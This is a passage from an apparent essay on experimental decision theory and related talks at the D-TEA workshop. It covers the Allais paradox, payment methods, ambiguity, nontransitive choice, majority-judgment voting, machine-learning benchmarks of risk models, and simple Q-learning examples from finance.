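With the average estimates, γ = 0.68 and δ = 0.98, a 1% chance gets a weight of 4.1%, a 10% chance 18.0%, an 11% chance 19.1% and a 99% chance 95.7%. Raising a chance from 10% to 11% therefore adds 1.1 percentage points of weight, while raising it from 99% to 100% adds 4.3. This is why ticket 1 matters more in Allais's first choice than in the second.

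With these weights, a person picks 1A if 5X is worth less than 1.24 times as much as X, and 2B if it is worth more than 1.06 times as much. Anyone between the two thresholds makes both of Allais's choices. But the average value function makes 5X worth 5^0.67 = 2.9 times as much as X, whatever the size of X, so someone with exactly these parameters would take the risk in both choices. People with these weights make Allais's choices only if extra money quickly loses its value to them once the sums are large.

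### A hundred times the money

Allais expected his paradox to appear when the sums were large relative to a person's wealth. Many economists have instead assumed that people break the axioms in laboratories because so little money is at stake. Gneezy, Halevy and colleagues (2024) tested both views on 955 students in Nairobi in *How Real is Hypothetical?*, which Yoram Halevy presented at D-TEA in 2025.

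X was either 100 Kenyan shillings (80 US cents) or 10,000 shillings ($80, the median participant's monthly income). The top prize was therefore $4 or $400. The 636 students who played for real money made one choice each, and the other 319 answered both questions hypothetically. Everyone also received about $3 for taking part.

| Stakes | Chose 1A | Chose 2A | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, real | 14.8% | 5.1% | 9.8 |
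| High, real | 56.0% | 31.8% | 24.1 |
| Low, hypothetical | 27.5% | 10.6% | 16.9 |
| High, hypothetical | 47.8% | 17.0% | 30.8 |

If everyone followed expected utility, the first two columns would be equal. The gap more than doubled when the real stakes rose, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.024). Random mistakes are unlikely to explain this, because they push both shares towards 50% and so make the high-stakes gap look smaller than it is.

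At low stakes, most of the students took the risk in both choices, which left little room for a gap. At high stakes, more of them were presumably near the point of switching, where the weight they put on certainty can change a decision. The result therefore doesn't mean that they reasoned worse for more money. Still, almost a third of the students offered 2A chose it, giving up a 10% chance of $400 for an 11% chance of $80. This is strange, because it is hard to believe that they valued $400 only slightly more than $80. Some may simply have picked the option more likely to pay.

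The experiment also bears on the objection that hypothetical questions and small payments distort choices. For these students, hypothetical choices with $80 at stake were a better guide to real choices at that level than real choices with 80 cents at stake. In the first choice, 56% took the safe option when the stakes were high and real, 48% when they were high but hypothetical, and 15% when they were low and real. Decision times followed the same pattern, with medians of 137, 136 and 118 seconds respectively.

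Hypothetical answers were still systematically wrong, since students underestimated their own caution at high stakes and overestimated it at low stakes. The evidence is also weaker for the paradox than for the separate choices. The hypothetical gap was 6.7 points too large and the low-stakes gap 14.4 points too small, but Gneezy and colleagues couldn't rule out that the two errors were the same size (p = 0.53). Their real-money design also can't show which individuals broke the axiom, because nobody made both choices. In the hypothetical high-stakes group, where everyone did, 38% made Allais's choices and 8% made the reverse pair.

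Older evidence fits this pattern. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko reviewed 81 experiments and called the Allais paradox "a fragile empirical finding". In their abstract, quoted in Conversable Economist's *The Allais Paradox Revisited* (2022), they list high hypothetical payoffs among the conditions that make it likely to appear.

### Paying for one choice out of many

Most experimenters ask each subject many questions and pay for one, drawn at random. This saves money and stops people from gambling with what they won earlier. But if the experimenter pays for one answer in 24, a "certain" $5 is really a 1-in-24 chance of $5. Someone who obeys the independence axiom will answer truthfully anyway, but an experimenter who is testing the axiom can't assume that subjects obey it. Gneezy and colleagues avoided the problem by having each participant make a single, paid choice, which required hundreds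 more participants.

Calford and Chakraborty (2025) presented a cheaper check in *Validated RIS*, which was on D-TEA's 2025 programme. They recruited 1,003 Americans online, who earned an average of about $8. Everyone first made 24 choices under random payment. Each person then learned whether the payment would come from those choices or from one last question, which repeated an earlier one. For about half the subjects, only the last answer determined the payment.

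One question offered a certain $5 or an 80% chance of $7. Under random payment, 82% took the certain $5, and 84% did when only that answer counted, so the payment method made no detectable difference. Another question divided both chances by four, offering a 25% chance of $5 or a 20% chance of $7. This time, 56% chose the safer option under random payment, and 75% did when only that answer counted.

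The independence axiom implies that people should choose the same way in both questions. The shares choosing the safe option differ by 26 percentage points under random payment, but by only 9 when a single answer counts. Calford and Chakraborty estimate that 69% of people choose consistently across the two questions, compared with 59% under the usual method. Some of the remaining inconsistency is noise, because only 83% gave the same answer when they saw the question about the certain $5 again.

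Attention may be part of the explanation. In another task, people said which of two pictures had more black dots, earning $6 if right and $1 if wrong. For one pair, 61% answered correctly under random payment and 84% did when it was the only answer that counted. Everyone prefers $6 to $1, so the improvement must come from effort. Calford and Chakraborty can't tell whether the lottery result has the same cause. They also tested only four questions, all for small sums, with 122 to 140 people in each single-payment group.

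The doubt about random payment is therefore justified for only some questions. In research on ambiguity, one team found that random payment made subjects look less averse to ambiguity, but Aoyama and Hanaki found no such effect, either in their own experiment or when they repeated the first team's.

### Is probability weighting about risk at all?

Experimenters usually tell subjects the odds. Outside the laboratory, people often learn the odds from experience, and they then seem to give rare events less weight than when they read the odds. Some of this difference, called the description–experience gap, comes from small samples. For example, if a gamble has a 5% chance of paying off, someone who tries it 20 times has a 36% chance of never seeing it pay off.

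At D-TEA in 2025, Ferdinand Vieider presented a paper, written with Ryan Oprea, on the gap between how people choose from descriptions and how they choose from experience. They described the options fully and also let subjects see samples from them, which added no information. According to Imai and colleagues, a team that includes Vieider, the usual insensitivity to probabilities disappeared and people chose roughly as standard theory predicts. If probability weights were a fixed taste, the samples shouldn't have changed them.

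In *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, Oprea (2024) removed the risk by having subjects value guaranteed payments that were split up to look like lotteries. For instance, $2.50 could be described as a tenth of $25 plus nine tenths of nothing. The same patterns appeared as with real lotteries, often just as strongly, and people who showed them in one kind of task tended to show them in the other. Oprea concludes that much of what looks like an attitude to risk is error caused by complexity. This conclusion depends on subjects having understood that the payments were guaranteed, since anyone who mistook them for lotteries would have produced the same patterns.

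The meta-analysis also casts doubt on whether the parameters describe stable tastes. The best predictor of a study's estimates was how the experimenters had asked the question, which shouldn't matter in prospect theory. Together, the recorded features of the studies explained only about a fifth of the variation in sensitivity to probabilities. The formula seems to summarise average behaviour well but predict the results of a new experiment poorly.

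### When subjects don't know the odds

Prospect theory can also cover ambiguity, if the weights depend on where the uncertainty comes from. A Parisian might bet on rain in Paris more readily than on rain in an unfamiliar city, even while thinking the two equally likely. Kothiyal, Spinu and Wakker (2014) tested this version of the theory in *An experimental test of prospect theory for predicting choice under ambiguity*, and Wakker presented the work at D-TEA that year. The theory predicted choices better than expected utility with subjective probabilities, Schmeidler's Choquet model, and maxmin, the rule of judging a bet by its worst case. It also predicted better than judging a bet by its best case alone or by a mix of the best and worst.

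A more recent test of maxmin concerned vaccines. HEC Paris lists a 2026 talk on it by Sara Le Roux, with Chandra Krishnamurthy, but no paper seems to be public. In the nearest substitute, *Decision Making under Uncertainty*, Echenique, Imai and Saito (2019) had students and a general sample of Americans make choices in a market setting as prices changed. Most subjects chose as if maximising some utility function and responded to prices in the direction that expected utility predicts, but not closely enough to satisfy the theory. Allowing for maxmin did not explain any more of their choices.

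In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) compared choices under known and unknown probabilities in laboratories at Berkeley and UCLA. Choices were as consistent with expected utility when the probabilities were unknown as when they were known. This counts against the view that ambiguity is the main reason people depart from the theory. However, there was more scope for alternative models when the probabilities were unknown, and subjects differed greatly.

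These results don't contradict Ellsberg, whose bets differ only in whether the odds are known. They suggest that maxmin fits this special case better than it fits people's choices in general.

### Preferences that go in a circle

Expected utility, maxmin and the usual form of prospect theory all assume transitivity. Experimenters have often seen people choose A over B, B over C and C over A, but these cycles might be mistakes. *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) uses response times to distinguish mistakes from real preferences. Michele Garagnani presented the paper at D-TEA in 2026.

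People decide faster when they have a strong preference and make more mistakes when they are close to indifferent, so mistakes tend to be slow. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that a person truly prefers A to B if, counting only the choices made within a time limit, the person picks A at least as often as B for every limit and more often for some. The proof allows for almost any kind of random error, provided that the errors average out to zero and stronger preferences produce faster choices.

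They applied the test to two earlier experiments. In one, each of 60 people made 960 choices between simple lotteries. In the other, each of 30 people chose 20 times between each pair from a set of five while in a brain scanner. Participants in both were paid for randomly drawn choices, so Calford and Chakraborty's doubts apply here too.

One person in the scanner usually preferred a 41% chance of $400 to a 38% chance of $425, and the 38% chance of $425 to a 35% chance of $450. But the same person chose the 35% chance of $450 over the 41% chance of $400 in 60% of trials. All three preferences passed the test. In this typical pattern, people accept a series of small trades but reject the same trades when they are combined into one big trade.

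The test could settle only 21% of possible cycles in the first experiment and 54% in the second. On average, 19% of the settled cycles in the first experiment and 14% in the second were genuinely nontransitive. But the proof applies to a person's true choice frequencies, which 20 repetitions measure only roughly. Someone with no preference would pick a given lottery at least 12 times out of 20 about a quarter of the time, so a few of the cycles may be due to chance.

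### Is the subject wrong, or the axiom?

Calford and Chakraborty could check their subjects' judgements of the dots against the right answer, but nobody can check choices between Allais's lotteries that way. Allais thought that sensible people could make those choices, and his 1953 article was about the behaviour of "rational man". Savage at first made the same choices, then set them out by ticket number, as in the table above, and decided that one of them had been a mistake. Mongin (2019) explains that economists were slow to accept the paradox because much depended on who was right.

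The number of people who make the Allais choices can't settle whether those choices are a mistake. Nontransitive choices are common too, yet few theorists would defend them. With nontransitive preferences, the person in the scanner could pay a small fee for each preferred swap and end up with the original lottery and less money. Whether the Allais choices are also a mistake depends on whether certainty is worth paying for, which is a matter for argument.

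Experiments can show whether people stand by their choices once they understand them better. Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023), in *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, found that subjects' choices partly reflected an incomplete understanding of the problem. When the experimenters explained it further, choices became more consistent with models of ambiguity aversion, whether or not they also fitted expected utility. Gilboa and Schmeidler consider a choice rational if the person does not regret it after hearing it analysed. By that test, the result is evidence for the ambiguity models. But the explanation covered only the decision problem itself, and people who accept it might still change their minds after seeing Al-Najjar and Weinstein's example of the sunk cost error.

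## Applications: voting, financial markets and artificial intelligence

A group's preferences can be circular even when no member's are. Suppose three voters rank candidates A–B–C, B–C–A and C–A–B. Two prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so whoever wins, a majority prefers another candidate. Condorcet described this problem more than 200 years ago. Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki, who opened the 2017 workshop, think the mistake is asking voters to compare candidates.

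### Majority judgment

Under majority judgment, each voter grades every candidate in words, for example from "Excellent" down to "To Reject". A candidate's median is the middle grade when their grades are sorted from best to worst, and the candidate with the highest median wins. Each median depends only on that candidate's grades, so the ranking can't contain a cycle, and a new candidate can't change the order of the others as long as voters keep their grades the same.

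The method in *Majority Judgment vs. Majority Rule* (Balinski and Laraki, 2017) breaks ties between candidates with the same median grade by comparing their grades outwards from the middle. In 2015 a jury of six at Paris Dauphine University used it to rank students for doctoral fellowships. One student received one Excellent, four Very Goods and one Good, and another received two Excellents, two Very Goods, one Good and one Passable. Both had a median of Very Good. The next grades out from the middle were two Very Goods for the first student, and an Excellent and a Good for the second. When neither pair is better outright, as here, the method ranks the student whose two grades are closer together higher, so the first student won the tie.

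The method's most controversial feature is that it can overrule a majority. Suppose five voters grade two candidates from 1 (worst) to 5 (best).

| Voter | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

A wins, although three of the five voters grade B higher. Balinski and Laraki think the majority is wrong in cases like this. Sorted from best to worst, A's grades are 5, 5, 3, 1, 1 and B's are 4, 2, 2, 1, 1. A's are at least as good in every position and better in three, so A "dominates" B. They argue that any reasonable method should respect domination, and majority rule doesn't. The three voters also prefer B by only one grade, while the other two prefer A by four. The political scientist Robert Dahl asked whether an apathetic majority should be able to override a passionate minority, and majority judgment sometimes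 prevents it from doing so.

But the example doesn't show that the median is the right way to combine grades, because the average also favours A, by 3 to 2. The median is even easier to manipulate here than the average. If voter 5 lowers A's grade from 3 to 1, A's median falls to 1 and B wins. If the average decided the winner, no voter who prefers B could change the result alone.

Balinski and Laraki say that majority judgment, their method, is the best at resisting strategic voting, but their proof that honest grading is the best strategy covers only "polarised" pairs of candidates. In such a pair, the voters who give one candidate higher grades give the other lower ones, and majority judgment always agrees with majority rule. Voter 5 doesn't fit this pattern, because he or she grades both candidates higher than voters 3 and 4 do.

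### Half the voters

Jean-François Laslier of the Paris School of Economics also spoke at the 2017 meeting, on how citizens react to new voting rules. *The strange "Majority Judgment"* (Laslier, 2018) gives a harder case, with 101 voters and marks out of 20.

| Number of voters | 50 | 50 | 1 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| B | 11 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

B wins, although 100 of the 101 voters prefer A. The two earlier defences don't work here. Neither candidate dominates the other, because B's 51st-best mark is 10 and A's is 9. There is also no passionate minority, since the only voter who prefers B does so by one point and everyone else prefers A by nine. The average marks are 14.4 for A and 5.5 for B.

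Laslier explains that maximising the median means picking the half of the electorate that is easiest to satisfy, then making its least satisfied member as happy as possible. B guarantees at least 10 to a group of 51 voters, while A can guarantee only 9 to a group that large. The 50 voters who gave B nothing don't count. Laslier considers this undemocratic, because democracy means that everyone participates.

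Another of Laslier's examples, which he credits to the mathematician Warren Smith, concerns the 2000 US presidential election. Balinski had told HEC Paris that Al Gore would have beaten George W. Bush if Ralph Nader, who had no chance, had not been on the ballot. Smith's invented electorate has three groups:

| Share of voters | Gore | Nader | Bush |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | 20 | 6 | 0 |
| 3% | 4 | 20 | 0 |
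| 48% | 2 | 0 | 20 |
| Median | 4 | 6 | 0 |

Nader wins even though only 3% of voters are his supporters, because Gore's voters rate Nader slightly more favorably than Nader's voters rate Gore. Gore still ranks above Bush, so Nader's presence hasn't changed the order of the other two. But Gore's voters would regret rating Nader so favorably.

Extra support can also make a winner lose. Nine friends grade two restaurants, and A's median grade is Quite Good while B's is Acceptable. Then two latecomers grade A Excellent and B Very Good. A's median stays the same, but B's rises to Good, so the group goes to B, even though both latecomers prefer A. Balinski and Laraki left their answer to this kind of objection for a separate paper.

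These examples depend on carefully chosen numbers, but one of Laslier's cases needs very little contrivance. Voters are placed on a line from 0 (left) to 1 (right) and give higher grades to candidates closer to them. They are evenly spread within each half of the line, but 51% are in the right half. Majority rule favours a candidate at 0.51, close to the centre. Under majority judgment, a candidate does best when the nearest half of the voters are as near as possible. Voters are packed slightly more tightly on the right, so the best position is about 0.75, in the middle of the right half, even though that side has only a tiny majority.

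Balinski and Laraki have evidence that real voters don't fall so neatly along a line. In an experiment at Orsay, near Paris, during the 2007 French presidential election, 1,705 of 1,733 valid ballots differed from one another, and 14.3% of voters gave the main candidates of the left and the right the same grade. This makes the example less realistic, but the problem doesn't depend on the line, because a median doesn't reflect how unhappy the less satisfied half of voters is.

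Larry Samuelson, who chaired the opening session, found the case for majority judgment convincing. "Now they need to persuade people to use them," he told HEC Paris, referring to the pair's methods.

### Theories of risk against machine learning

Liang (2025) notes in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* that machine learning can now predict some behaviour, including bargaining and choice under uncertainty, better than classic economic models can. This gives theorists a new way to judge their work, because a theory that predicts much worse than an algorithm that only finds patterns has missed something about the behaviour.

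At D-TEA in 2021, Indira Puri of MIT presented joint work with Drew Fudenberg that applied this test to theories of risk. Gilboa told HEC Paris that he was particularly impressed by the work and hoped to link such ideas with computer science at the next meeting.

Puri's "simplicity theory" assumes that people dislike lotteries with many possible outcomes. The value of a lottery is its expected utility minus a penalty, C(n), which grows with the number of outcomes n and is zero for a sure payment. *Evaluating and Extending Theories of Choice Under Risk* (Fudenberg and Puri, 2021) combines this penalty with cumulative prospect theory, a later version of prospect theory that applies its weights to the chance of winning at least a given amount.

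The 2023 version of the paper uses data collected a year after the talk. The researchers asked 201 people online what guaranteed amount of money they valued as much as each of 30 lotteries. The lotteries had two, four or six outcomes and paid between $1 and $10. The researchers then tested how well each model predicted answers for lotteries they had not used to fit it.

| Model | Mean squared error | Score |
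|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 4.284 | 0% |
| Expected utility | 3.083 | 62% |
| Prospect theory | 2.814 | 76% |
| Cumulative prospect theory | 2.514 | 91% |
| Simplicity theory | 2.486 | 92% |
| Cumulative prospect theory with simplicity | 2.477 | 93% |
| Best machine learning algorithm | 2.337 | 100% |

A model's score is its improvement over expected value divided by the algorithm's improvement over expected value. For the combined model, it is (4.284 − 2.477) / (4.284 − 2.337) = 0.93.

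The differences among the top three theories are well within the margin of error. The algorithm, k-means, is also a limited benchmark. It sorts people into groups with similar answers and predicts each person's answer from what the rest of the group said about the same lottery, so unlike a theory, it can't predict anything about a lottery that nobody has valued yet. Fudenberg and Puri expect that a neural network might do better with millions of observations. A score of 100% doesn't mean accurate predictions, because the algorithm's typical error was about $1.50 on lotteries that paid at most $10.

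The best model sorts people into three groups. In the largest, 42% of the sample, having two outcomes instead of one lowers the estimated value of a lottery otherwise worth $5 by about 11 cents, and having six lowers it by about 17 cents. In the smallest group, the reductions are about 46 and 53 cents. Most of the reduction thus comes from losing certainty, and further outcomes add little.

Such estimates can be fragile, as an attempt to apply the model outside the laboratory shows. From 2005 to 2008 a South African bank offered savings accounts that paid no interest but entered customers in a monthly draw for up to a million rand. Among the bank's employees, 63% opened one. In *Simplicity and Probability Weighting in Choice under Risk*, Fudenberg and Puri used their original estimates to predict 64% with the combined model and 84% with cumulative prospect theory alone. With the later data,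 the combined model's predictions fell to between 7% and 46%, depending on the group, so the original close match now looks like luck. Fudenberg and Puri had called the exercise speculative from the start.

A high score can also come more from fitting a theory's parameters to the data than from the theory itself. In *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026), which uses a different benchmark, cumulative prospect theory scores 97% when fitted to the data and 64% with parameters taken from earlier research. With parameters drawn at random from the whole permitted range, its predictions are worse than guessing the midpoint of each lottery.

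### Artificial intelligence on the programme

AI became prominent at D-TEA only in 2024, when it was the general theme of the invited talks. Christian List spoke on free will and Nura Sidarus on the neuroscience of volition and agency, both of which are relevant to whether a machine makes choices in the sense that a person does. Decision theorists usually assume that they are studying an agent with options.

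In the third talk, according to D-TEA, the philosopher Daniel Andler asked whether decision theorists can learn anything from "a Fundamental Limit of Artificial Intelligence". The talk's title doesn't specify the limit, but the word "fundamental" suggests a limit of principle. Alan Turing proved one in 1936, when he showed that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Faster computers and better algorithms don't change that result. If Andler's limit is of this kind, AI's rapid progress since 2024 doesn't refute it. If he instead claimed that AI systems would fail at some particular task, later systems could prove him wrong.

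AI is a small part of the workshop's record. The programmes for 2013 to 2017, 2021, 2025 and 2026 list no title on AI safety or on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. HEC Paris names no talk on AI in its report on 2018, and its report on 2019 has only Gilboa's related remark about insuring autonomous cars. Its article on the 2022 meeting mentions neither AI nor computer science, despite Gilboa's hopes.

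A few other talks were on related subjects. In 2021 Modibo Camara gave one subtitled "Turing meets von Neumann and Morgenstern", according to the Paris School of Economics. The subtitle presumably refers to the fact that maximising expected utility can take too much computation. For example, someone with 30 yes-or-no decisions that affect one another has more than a billion combinations to compare. In 2026 Paul Cheung spoke about people's preferences for robo-advisers, programs that give investment advice.

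### How Q-learning works

Two other talks in 2026 concerned Q-learning. A program that uses this algorithm keeps a number, Q(a), for each action *a* it can take. This number is its estimate of what the action is worth. After taking the action and receiving a reward *r*, the program updates the estimate:

Q(a) becomes Q(a) + α(r − Q(a))

The learning rate α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far each new reward moves the estimate. Suppose α is 0.2 and a trading program starts with an estimate of 0 for some price. It quotes that price and earns 10, so the estimate becomes 0 + 0.2 × (10 − 0) = 2. It quotes the price again and earns 5, so the estimate becomes 2 + 0.2 × (5 − 2) = 2.6.

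The program usually takes the action with the highest estimate but occasionally tries another at random. In the full version of the algorithm, the estimates also depend on the situation and include the value of what the program can do next. The program needs no probabilities or model of the market, so it avoids the theorists' problem of choosing a prior, but it learns only from the actions it tries.

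Jean-Edouard Colliard's invited talk was about Q-learning in financial markets. A simple example, which is not Colliard's model, shows why the subject matters to economists. Two programs sell the same asset, and each can charge a high or a low margin. Each earns 1.5 per round if both charge the high margin, and 1 if both charge the low one. If only one charges the low margin, it gets all the customers and earns 2, while the other earns nothing. This is another prisoner's dilemma, so standard theory predicts low margins.

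Now suppose that each program has tried the low margin only when the other was charging it too. Both estimate 1.5 for high and 1 for low, so both charge the high margin. With α at 0.1, one of them tries the low margin at random and earns 2. Its estimate for low rises to only 1.1, so it goes back to high. The other program earned nothing in that round, so its estimate for high falls to 1.35, which is still above 1. Customers can therefore pay the high margin for a long time, although the programs have never communicated and have no plan to cooperate. This would make it hard for a regulator to find evidence of an agreement.

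Bad luck can cause the opposite problem. Suppose a quote earns 1 on 95% of trades and loses 10 on the rest, often because the customer knew something the dealer didn't. It earns 0.45 on average. If the program's estimate is 0.45 and the next trade loses 10, the estimate falls to about −0.6. Not trading is worth 0, so the program stops offering the profitable quote and returns to it only when it happens to experiment.

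### Learning in categories

The other talk, by Philippe Jehiel, opened the 2026 meeting. HEC Paris lists it as "Coarse Q-learning: Indifference, Indeterminacy, and Instability", with Aviman Satpathy as co-author. "Coarse" seems to refer to a learner who keeps one estimate for a whole category of actions instead of one for each action.

A commuter's choices illustrate how that might lead to indifference (again, the example isn't theirs). In the morning the only way to work is the bus, which is quick and worth 2. In the evening the commuter can take the bus, which gets stuck in traffic and is worth 0, or walk, which is worth 1.2. Someone who kept separate estimates for the morning and evening buses would soon learn to walk home.

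Now suppose the commuter has a single estimate for "the bus". After a run of evenings on foot, all recent bus rides were morning ones, so the estimate rises towards 2 and the bus looks better than walking. But if the commuter takes the bus both ways, the average ride is worth 1, and walking looks better. The estimate therefore moves towards 1.2, where the commuter is indifferent between the bus and walking. With a low learning rate, this happens when the commuter takes the bus home on two evenings out of three, because the average value of a ride is then 2 / (1 + 2/3) = 1.2. More experience doesn't correct the mistake, because the commuter still groups morning and evening rides together.

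In 2018, Anna Rubinchik presented a related finding about animals, using a simple model in which a rat in a labyrinth follows either smell or light. She told HEC Paris that attention to one feature of a problem may prevent an animal from finding what works in a new environment. The commuter who noticed the type of transport but missed the time of day has the same difficulty.
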